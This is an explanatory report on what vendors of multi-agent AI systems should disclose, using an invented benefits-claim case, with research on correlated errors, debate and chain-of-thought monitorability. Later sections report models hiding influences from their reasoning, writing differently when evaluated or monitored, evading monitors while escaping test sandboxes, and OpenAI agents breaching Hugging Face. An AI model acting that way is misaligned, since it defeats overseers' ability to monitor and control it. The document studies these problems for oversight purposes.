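| gpt-oss, maths | 49.7% | 49.0% | 54.9% | −1.7 points |
| gpt-oss, biology | 53.2% | 56.9% | 62.2% | +0.9 |
| Gemma, biology | 39.9% | 45.5% | 60.9% | +3.3 |
| Gemma, maths | 36.2% | 47.4% | 56.6% | +12.2 |

The percentages show how often the selected answer was correct, and the last column shows how much accuracy rose or fell once the selected agent spoke. With Gemma on maths, the software would have done 11 points better by choosing at random instead of by confidence. Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error for the lower three rows, so the small differences may mean little.

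The agents were overconfident in all four settings. In the first, their confidence averaged 79 percent, but they were right 52 percent of the time. If an agency let the system decide whenever its raw confidence score reached 70 percent, three quarters of the answers would pass, and only 59 percent of those would be correct. The researchers then used other problems to convert the scores into realistic probabilities. After that, 14 percent of the answers passed, and 91 percent of those were correct. The conversion can't add information that the scores lack. With Gemma on maths, for example, correct answers tended to have slightly lower confidence than wrong ones.

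In the first setting, the chosen agent publicly committed to a different answer from its private one about a fifth of the time, and 62 percent of these new answers matched nothing in the discussion it could see. In one example, the correct answer was 27, and three agents privately proposed 27, 24 and 30, all with a confidence of 78. The software broke the tie by choosing the agent listed first, which had proposed 27, but that agent then wrote 24. The group recovered in the next round and finished with 27.

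That agent started with the right answer in its private vote but told the others something different, so a log of private votes would have misled readers about its public messages, and vice versa. A disclosure has to specify which of the two logs it contains, and ideally the system keeps both. But a vendor shouldn't force agents to stick to their private answers, since changing them improved accuracy in three of the four settings.

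The card would need additions before a benefits agency could use it. It has no field for shared memory, although agents in this system saw a summary plus the five most recent messages, and none for the approval rule, which required all the agents to endorse an answer. The most serious gap is that the completed card in the paper doesn't mention an evaluator that had access to reference material, marked the submitted answers and sent a hint into the next round. The group solved 89 percent of the problems, compared with 79 percent for a single agent that revised its own work, and it used nearly 13 times as many tokens. An agency has no evaluator that already knows whether a claimant is eligible, so it can't expect similar results from the same agents.

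### What current products disclose

Public descriptions of multi-agent products tend to describe the agents' roles but not how the agents settle on an answer. Moore describes Anthropic's Claude Science as a coordinating agent with specialist agents and a reviewer that checks citations, calculations and figures. The product keeps an auditable history of its outputs. Whether the reviewer provides the independent check its name suggests depends on which model does the reviewing, what it reads and whether it can block a result. Moore asks whether an institution could later reconstruct what information an agent received, or how the reviewer decided an analysis was acceptable.

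OpenAI's subagents each work from their own context, so they are less likely to have copied one another. But "the main agent combines the results" doesn't specify a rule for combining them, and an outsider would still want to know what happens when two subagents disagree.

xAI encrypts its sub-agents' reasoning, so the user can't tell whether any of them objected to the leader's response. Of the three products, xAI's is the clearest about who has the last word and the least help with dissent.

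None of these descriptions would let a case handler interpret a vote. A vendor that builds on such a product has to log the missing facts itself or ask the provider for them.

### Version B, filled in

The table shows how the vendor of the invented benefits system could describe Version B. The middle column applies to every claim until the vendor changes the design, and the right-hand column is the record for this claimant.

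| Field | Every claim | This claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All five agents request the same fixed version of one model | Agent 3 got an older model because the provider was at capacity |
| Effort and safeguards | High effort; safety checks on | All five finished; no safeguard intervened |
| Task | All five have identical instructions: count the insured weeks and decide eligibility | No change |
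| Material | The full file and the current rule; no web search | The software cut nothing |
| Contact | Each agent answers alone, then reads the others' answers and reasons and answers again; text only | Alone, three agents found against the claimant and two in favour |
| Memory | Nothing carries over from other claims | Nothing carried over |
| Stopping rule | The process ends after the second answers, whether or not the agents agree | It ended there |
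| Aggregation rule | A simple program counts the second answers; three that match decide, otherwise a person does | Four against, one in favour |
| Final text | The program puts the majority's count into a fixed sentence | "Not eligible, 24 weeks" |
| Dissent | The system keeps all ten answers with their reasons | Agent 5 counted 26 weeks; Agent 2 did too at first, then changed to 24 |
| Not known | How often the agents make the same mistake; the model's opaque serial depth | Whether the written reasons are the real ones |

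The statement "Four of five agents found against the claimant" is still true, but it now looks less convincing. Agent 2 changed sides after reading the other agents' answers, and Agent 3 ran on a model the agency hadn't chosen. Only Agents 1 and 4 reached that finding on the intended model and held it throughout.

The case handler needs only a summary of the table. The screen could read: "Not eligible, 24 weeks. Four of five agents agreed after discussion. One counted 26 weeks, including two from the second job that the others treated as overlap." The handler can then check the payslips for those two weeks. If the second job covered weeks that the first didn't, the claimant has the 26 weeks she needs.

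## Judging what agreement among several agents is worth

The claimant in Version B lost by four votes to one. That result deserves more trust than a single model's answer if the five agents tend to make different mistakes. On the vendor's form, the entry for how often they make the same mistake is "not known", so nobody can judge how much more to trust the vote.

### What five votes are worth

Suppose half of all claims are eligible, and each agent gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of three cases:

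- Exactly three agents are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five agents judge whether claims are true, and each is right 70 percent of the time independently of the others, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time. All five are right on 0.7⁵ = 0.168 of claims and wrong on 0.3⁵ = 0.0024, so a unanimous verdict is right 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.0024) = 98.6 percent of the time.

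Now suppose that on 60 percent of claims all five agents repeat one shared judgement, which is right 70 percent of the time. This could happen if they share a model or a first draft. On the other 40 percent they judge independently, as before.

- The majority is right on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755 of claims.
- The agents are unanimous and right on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.168 = 0.487 of claims.
- They are unanimous and wrong on 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.0024 = 0.181 of claims.

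A unanimous verdict is now right 0.487 / (0.487 + 0.181) = 72.9 percent of the time, barely better than one agent alone. The agents are also unanimous on 67 percent of claims, up from 17 percent, so the system would look much more certain.

| Result | Right if independent | Right if 60% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any majority | 83.7% | 75.5% |
| Three to two | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Four to one | 92.7% | 92.7% |
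| Five to nothing | 98.6% | 72.9% |

In the right-hand column, a four-to-one vote is better evidence than a unanimous one, because a dissenter proves that the agents weren't all repeating the same judgement. The overlap between real agents' judgements is less clear-cut, so this isn't a reason to prefer split votes in general.

When agents are independent, the strength of their combined evidence depends only on the margin of the vote. Each net vote multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so a three-to-two result is worth exactly as much as one agent's answer. In Version B, the vote was three to two until Agent 2 changed sides, making it four to one. If Agent 2 found a real error in its own count, its changed vote adds some evidence. If it simply deferred to the majority, the claimant faces evidence that appears to be 92.7 percent strong but is only 70 percent strong.

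### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. The errors of more accurate models also overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies, so an agency that buys five good models from five vendors gets less independence than it might expect.

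The same researchers simulated the effect on job applicants. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 percent would have got none. A claimant who appeals to a second agency that uses a different model may face a milder form of the same problem.

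On a yes-or-no question, two agents that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is whether they go wrong on the same claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

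effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. Nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes, and five are worth just under 2. In the invented case above, the correlation is 0.6, so the five agents are worth about 1.5 votes.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Unanimous independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The panel was right only 72 percent of the time overall, so unanimity was still informative, more so than in the invented case. The panel scored almost the same as its best member on this test and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

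The usual remedy is to mix model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They start from an exact formula for how often two judges are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers read each model's judgement from its internal numbers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When the researchers read the numbers another way, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

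The formula explains why mixing families did so little. If two agents are each wrong 30 percent of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 16.6 to 14.5 percent of claims. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each agent's error rate to 20 percent reduces shared errors to 9.8 percent. A vendor may therefore gain more from more accurate agents than from more varied ones.

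Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. The agency could ask each agent, in separate requests, whether the claimant is eligible and whether the claimant is ineligible. If two agents both answer yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. But agents that are consistently wrong pass the check, so it gives only a minimum for how often agents share mistakes. In the tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted in writing were false, and the check could prove that at least 11 percent were false.

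The simplest way to collect votes is to ask one model the same question many times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each test. On graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current models get many more of these questions right, but the comparison with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini is likely to stay relevant for longer. GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate but repeated itself less, and its agreement was a better guide to whether it was right, so a model can be more consistent without being more accurate.

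If every model answers a question wrongly, no vote among them can produce the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that such questions are 2.5 to 8.3 times as common in open-ended maths and code as correlations between pairs of models would suggest. Multiple-choice tests have almost no such questions, presumably because some model guesses the right option. An agency that tests its agents for shared mistakes should therefore compare their week counts as well as their verdicts, since a yes-or-no answer is easy to guess.

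### One agent or several at the same cost

Vendors can often show that a team of agents beats a single agent, but the team has usually used more computing, and a single agent given the same amount might have done as well.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents under the same limit on reasoning tokens. It tests five team designs, using models from three families, on questions that require linking several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 percent correct and the teams between 33 and 39 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent and the best team effectively tied, at 42.6 and 42.3 percent. The teams did clearly better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

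They argue from theory that one agent's message to another can't contain more information about the right answer than the material the first agent read, and often contains less because the agent has summarised. The argument assumes that a single agent makes full use of what it reads. When the researchers replaced 70 percent of the text with random tokens, a team that worked through the question in steps beat the single agent. A benefits file full of bad scans may be closer to that case than a clean file is.

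The type of task can matter more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a mostly Google team, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team design with equal tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On a planning game in which each step restricts the next, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

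Checking the agents' work also made a large difference. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, the team amplified errors by a factor of 17. A central coordinator kept that factor to about 4. The researchers' statistical model explains only 37 percent of the variation in performance, so these are tendencies rather than rules.

A benefits claim involves both parallel and sequential tasks. Two agents could check residence and employment at the same time because they are separate questions. Counting weeks across overlapping jobs is a single chain of steps, and splitting it among agents would probably do harm.

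A team designed for its task can also outperform a single agent without using more tokens. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes a method that searches for a team design by generating candidates and selecting among them. The resulting teams solved 42.7 percent of a set of software problems. A single agent using the same model, with ten attempts and an AI judge to pick the best, used more tokens and solved 37.8 percent.

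### When discussion helps

A team's advantage over a single agent can come from counting several answers or from letting the agents talk, which researchers usually call debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates these two effects. Five copies of a small model answered each question, and the researchers took a majority vote. The agents then read one another's answers and could revise their own before a second vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models.

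| Task | Qwen, vote only | Qwen, two rounds of discussion | Llama, vote only | Llama, two rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School maths | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Medical exam | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Common sense | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |

Discussion clearly hurt performance on the two kinds of maths. On other tasks, the effects were small and sometimes went in opposite directions for the two models. Longer discussions mostly made performance worse, and Qwen's arithmetic score fell to 67 percent after five rounds. These models are much weaker than those a vendor would use today, but counting insured weeks is the kind of task on which discussion hurt them most.

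Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which each agent becomes more inclined towards an answer whenever a neighbour gives it. Right and wrong answers attract agents in proportion to how common they already are, so the average belief in the right answer stays where it started, though a particular discussion can move it a long way in either direction. The model leaves out the possibility that a good argument will beat a popular one, which is what people hope for from discussion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the model alongside a rival proof that discussion can improve on the first vote under different assumptions.

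*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) later used 23 small open-weight models to compare discussion among three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine separate answers, so that each method had nine responses. Discussion beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three of the five tasks, but the vote matched or beat discussion on all five. Discussion also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote. Teams of different models scored about one point lower with discussion than with a vote among the same models. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange.

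Two of their side findings bear on disclosure. Giving the agents distinct personalities, a common way to create variety, lowered accuracy. Some discussions also grew longer than the models could take in, and the software cut them without warning. That fault alone made discussion look 1.8 points worse than voting. A vendor's agents could fail in the same way, which is another reason to record whether the software cut any input.

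Even the gains from the first exchange may have little to do with other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which agents revise their own answers without seeing anyone else's. The agents that self-corrected improved at least as much as those that debated.

Discussion helps most when a minority has the right answer and can show the others why. *When Debate Helps* (2026) distinguishes between wrong majorities that discussion corrects and right majorities that it overturns. Vendors could report a figure for each. Discussion can also help when one participant has information that another lacks. According to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debate did better than direct answers in tests where the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, but results on other tasks were mixed.

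The rule for ending the discussion also affects the results. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that requiring consensus improved results by 2.8 percent on knowledge questions, while voting improved them by 13.2 percent on reasoning questions.

Discussion should have helped in our claimant's case, because any agent could check the two disputed weeks against the payslips. The log would have to record whether Agent 2 did so before it changed its answer.

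### The same committee on another run

The same agents might have reached a different decision a minute later. *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, March 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Committees of five agents argued about policy questions for 20 rounds and then voted in private. Some committees had roles (a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security), while others had none. Some consisted of five copies of one model, and others of five models from four companies. Each combination of roles and models debated 12 questions, about 20 times each, with identical input.

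The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. Output can still vary at that setting, contrary to what many people expect. Cloud servers don't always do their arithmetic in exactly the same way, and a long discussion can magnify the tiny differences that result.

In every round, each agent stated how strongly it favoured each of three options. The researchers averaged these preferences within each run and measured how far apart the runs were. They then estimated λ, the rate at which that distance grew: over t rounds it multiplies by about e^(λt). For a question about health insurance, the results were:

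| Committee | λ without roles | λ with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| Five different models | 0.095 | 0.052 |

Without roles, the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold between rounds 3 and 20 for identical models and fivefold for different models. Roles and mixed models each made the runs drift apart faster, but combining them did not make the runs drift apart faster than roles alone. The effect of roles is less general than this table suggests, because among committees of identical models, roles increased the divergence on six of the 12 questions and reduced it on the other six.

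On a question about immigration rules, 45 percent of runs ended in something other than the most common decision when the agents had roles, compared with none when they did not. Deleting the chair's special instructions also brought the figure to zero. The chair, whose job was to draw the views together, had changed its preference nearly three times per run, while each of the other agents averaged less than one change. Letting agents see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the divergence on all four questions where the researchers tried it.

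Shimao and colleagues also tried six wordings of the immigration question, once each, and got one decision four times and another twice. This is weak evidence that wording matters, because repeated runs with identical wording produced minority decisions 45 percent of the time.

These were policy questions with no right answer, and the researchers had designed the options to be about equally appealing. Results should vary less for a claim under a clear rule, but someone shown a single run on a borderline claim can't tell whether the result was stable. At a rate of 45 percent, a second run would match the first only about half the time. Both transcripts might read well and lead sensibly to opposite decisions, so a persuasive transcript doesn't show that another run would reach the same decision.

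The vendor can run a sample of old claims many times and publish how often the decision changes. It should give the number of runs, because even after 20 identical results for one claim, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 14 percent. Before sending a refusal, the agency could also repeat the run a few times and pass the claim to a person if the results differ.

### Who is responsible for the whole answer

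Agents can also behave differently in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The agents were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

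With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A good result for a single agent therefore doesn't show how a team of the same agents will behave, and neither does a good result for the team on a different task.

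The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for the recommender and held consistently for only one model. The AI model that labelled the behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

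Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

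In Version B, all five agents decide the whole claim, which should limit this problem. If the vendor instead had one agent assess dates and another assess residence, each could do its part properly without any agent checking whether the combined answer made sense. The disclosure should then name the agent that checks the final result and state whether that agent can block or change it.

Agents can behave even worse when they serve different people, as they would if a claimant's own AI agent dealt with the agency's. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. Separate agents that could message one another generally produced worse results for the group. On the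 computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for one shared agent.

A large team can also have few active members. When the number of agents sharing the budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Reporting that sixteen agents worked on a problem could therefore be very misleading.

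In the group orders, one user had a special request, and in at least 94 percent of completed runs someone sent it to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the message when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. A log that lists only sent messages would look complete but miss this gap. To be useful, a log must also record what the deciding agent had received by the time it decided.

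Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, higher than the shared agent's 84.3 percent. The poor results came partly from how the researchers first set up the teams, and a vendor can change that setup.

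### What should change a reader's mind

By the earlier arithmetic, five independent agents that are each right 70 percent of the time do as well together as one agent that is right 84 percent of the time. If they share 60 percent of their judgements, a single agent needs to be right only 76 percent of the time to beat them. The labels "single model" and "multi-agent system" don't give the case handler a reason to trust an answer more, because a "single model" may have answered the question 20 times and reported the most common result, while a "multi-agent system" may be one model reading its own opinion five times.

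Readers most need to know how often the whole system is right on similar claims, compared with its best single agent at the same cost. For a particular vote, they need the agents' answers before they saw one another's, and the correlation between their errors. They also need to know whether agents that talked could check facts or only count opinions, and who was responsible for the result if the agents divided the work. Without these facts, the number of agents adds very little, and the number of model families adds only slightly more.

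The vendor of Version B could report its main figures like this: "On 1,000 past claims with known outcomes, the best single agent was right 88 percent of the time and the vote was right 93 percent of the time. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.5. When we ran each claim ten times, the decision changed at least once for 4 percent of claims." These figures are invented, but any vendor with a set of settled claims could produce real ones. The vendor of Version A could also publish its accuracy and its rate of changed decisions. If its one model was right on 94 percent of the same claims and changed its decisions no more often, the agency would have good reason to choose Version A over the five agents.

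## Reporting whether the chain of thought can be trusted

The vendor's accuracy figures would show how often the benefits system is right, but not whether the week count was the real reason for this claimant's refusal. The model's chain of thought about her claim might show that, but only if it reflects what produced the answer. Developers and researchers can test whether it does, but they first need to establish which text they are reading.

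### Raw text, summaries and explanations

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort what an observer can see into four tiers. The tiers, starting with the closest to the computation, are the model's internal numbers, the raw chain of thought, a processed version of it such as a developer's summary, and the explanation a user reads on the screen or in a report.

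Suppose the raw text on our claim includes a count of 26 weeks, a note that the jobs may overlap, a description of one payslip as "unclear" and a final count of 24. A summary might read, "Compared both jobs and counted 24 insured weeks." The letter to the claimant then cites the 26-week rule and the total. Neither the summary nor the letter is false, but the summary omits the doubt about the payslip, which the case handler most needed to see. Li and colleagues warn that summaries can drop hedges and self-corrections, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They ran experiments only on internal numbers and raw text, so this effect is plausible, but they did not measure it.

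An explanation that the model writes after its answer has a further weakness, because it can't have helped produce that answer. It may still be an accurate account of the decision.

Anthropic and OpenAI show customers at most summaries of their models' reasoning, and xAI encrypts its sub-agents' reasoning. Some open-weight models still show their reasoning in full. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its own model's monitorability with that of GLM-5.3-Flash partly because GLM exposes its full chain of thought.

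Evaluators sometimes get more access than customers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that developers in a pilot risk assessment by METR, a non-profit evaluator, gave it raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. The vendor of the benefits system would normally have the same access as customers. If it tests only the summaries it receives, it should state that its results apply to those summaries.

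### Faithfulness and monitorability are separate claims

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the system's computation, and monitorable if a reader, usually another AI model, can tell from it what the system did and why. Li and colleagues argue that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other, and they report an experiment in each direction.

In one study, a small DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanied text identifying a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step corresponded to part of the model's computation.

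Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but matched the human grades only 42 percent of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have matched 53 percent. The graders caught 4 of the 34 wrong analyses produced by three models. Two human graders with the same material agreed moderately well, so the mismatch came mostly from the AI graders.

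In the other experiment, the researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor identified the answers that the hints had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, so nobody could confirm that the chain of thought was faithful.

A developer could report a good monitoring score even if the chain of thought contributed nothing to it. Li and colleagues want anyone who publishes a claim to state which property it concerns and what kind of text was examined, and to mark each step in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. This would add perhaps three lines to a system card.

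### One test, step by step

The most common test changes one thing in the prompt and asks whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell that it mattered. Researchers at OpenAI developed the version now in wide use, and Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set out the arithmetic. With invented numbers, an agency could apply it to the foreign address like this:

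1. Make two copies of the file that differ only in the address, and run each 1,000 times. Suppose the system refuses 600 times with the foreign address and 450 times with a local one.
2. Work out the smallest share of the 600 refusals that the address must have influenced: (600 − 450) / 600 = 25 percent.
3. Give a reader the chains of thought from those 600 refusals and count how many present the address as a factor. Suppose 30 do, which is 5 percent.
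4. Divide the second share by the first: 5 / 25 = 0.2.

The score is min(1, π / R), where π is the share of chains that state the influence and R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. The refusal rate is p₁ with the foreign address and p₀ without it. A score below 1 means that the chains leave out the address more often than they could if they described the decision accurately. The true score may be lower than 0.2, because the address may also have influenced refusals that would have happened anyway.

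The number of runs matters. With 100 runs of each file and the same percentages, the real gap in refusals could be from about 1 to 29 points. Bürger and colleagues count only effects larger than 8 points. The Beam report uses 30 responses for each version of a prompt, over many prompts. It picks the prompts with one batch of responses and scores them with another. Using the same batch for both would favour prompts on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

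A reader who blamed the address every time would get a perfect score on this test. Many developers therefore multiply the share of real influences that the reader catches by the share of unaffected cases that the reader correctly clears. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls this product by its usual name, g-mean². A reader that catches 80 percent of real influences and clears 90 percent of unaffected cases scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Some papers instead report the square root, called g-mean, which would be 0.85 for the same reader, so a disclosure has to specify which measure it uses. Bürger and colleagues leave out the share of unaffected cases correctly cleared because experiments of this kind seldom prove that a factor had no influence.

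The test shows that the address influenced at least a quarter of the refusals, but not which ones, so it can't establish whether the address influenced our claimant's. It also counts only influences that change the outcome, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out. If the address made the model read her payslips more harshly, but the model would have refused her anyway, the test wouldn't detect that influence.

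Other tests measure whether the text reveals the steps a model took, or whether a reader can use it to predict something about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. Models that score higher on one of these tests don't always score higher on the others. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between monitorability and controllability (a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on request) depended on which tests the researchers chose. A low controllability score is therefore a poor substitute for testing monitorability directly.

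### What the tests have found

Until recently, monitoring a model's chain of thought seemed to work when the model needed the text to solve the problem. In studies where the text failed to mention a hint or bias, the model could answer the question without writing anything, so the text could have been a justification for an answer it had already reached. Bürger and colleagues recount that a Google DeepMind team led by Emmons found in 2025 that monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect when models needed the text. The same year, OpenAI researchers led by Baker found that monitors reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks.

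Bürger and colleagues then showed that the rule is too simple. They kept only answers that the model gave less than 1 percent of the time when it had to reply at once, so it must have needed the chain of thought to reach them. On a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers and another clinical attribute at least 24 percent. The chain of thought almost never mentioned either. Since these diagnoses were correct, using the attributes may have been good medicine, but a doctor reading the chain of thought would not have known that they influenced the diagnosis.

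Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model can need the chain of thought for one part of a problem while another factor affects the answer separately. For example, the model might write out a conversion of laboratory values, then account for the patient's age within a single forward pass. They expect the chain of thought to become reliable only when the model needs many consecutive forward passes to handle that factor. This is still a hypothesis, and the four models they tested, from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, are weaker than the best current ones.

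An agency that wants to repeat the stricter test would have to use a target that is harder to guess than the verdict, such as the week count, because a model that guesses "eligible" or "not eligible" will often be right.

For the strongest models, the broadest results come from the UK AI Security Institute. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gave the main figures:

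- The institute now puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon for maths without written working at about 40 minutes (the system card gave about 31), and that of earlier models at no more than about 6.
- Other recent models share Astra's pattern on controllability: they follow instructions to leave things out better than older models, but not over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.
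- In the least protected of several simulated sandboxes, 45 percent of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm. For earlier models the figure was under 15 percent.

The 45 percent figure comes from the institute's test of a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, and it excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor saw only the model's actions, so the result is not evidence against reading the chain of thought. If anything, it is a reason to let monitors see more than actions. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

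Models may also write differently when they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that they were being monitored. A developer who reports a monitoring score should therefore state what information the model had about the monitor.

Even so, a chain of thought can be very informative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report, which says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time. This is OpenAI's estimate of its own product's performance, but investigators later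 reconstructed much of what happened from about 1,300 transcripts, which they could hardly have done if the agents' reasoning had been meaningless.

### Five proposed disclosures

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose five things that developers should report with each major model. They chose these from 21 candidates, using criteria that included how informative each would be, how easily outsiders could verify it, and how willing developers would be to supply it. They then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026.

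| Disclosure | Question | What the developer would report | Audit result for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access and architecture specifications | Does the model still reason in text, and does it need to? | Access to raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with design details they can check | Partial |
| Naturalness | Can people read the text? | Average legibility from 0 to 4, by type of task | Partial |
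| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation? | Scores on several tests, before and after post-training | Partial |
| Detection | Does the monitor catch harmful behaviour? | Share of harmful behaviour that gets past it | Partial |
| Uplift | Does reading the text help? | Results with actions only, reasoning only, and everything | Full |

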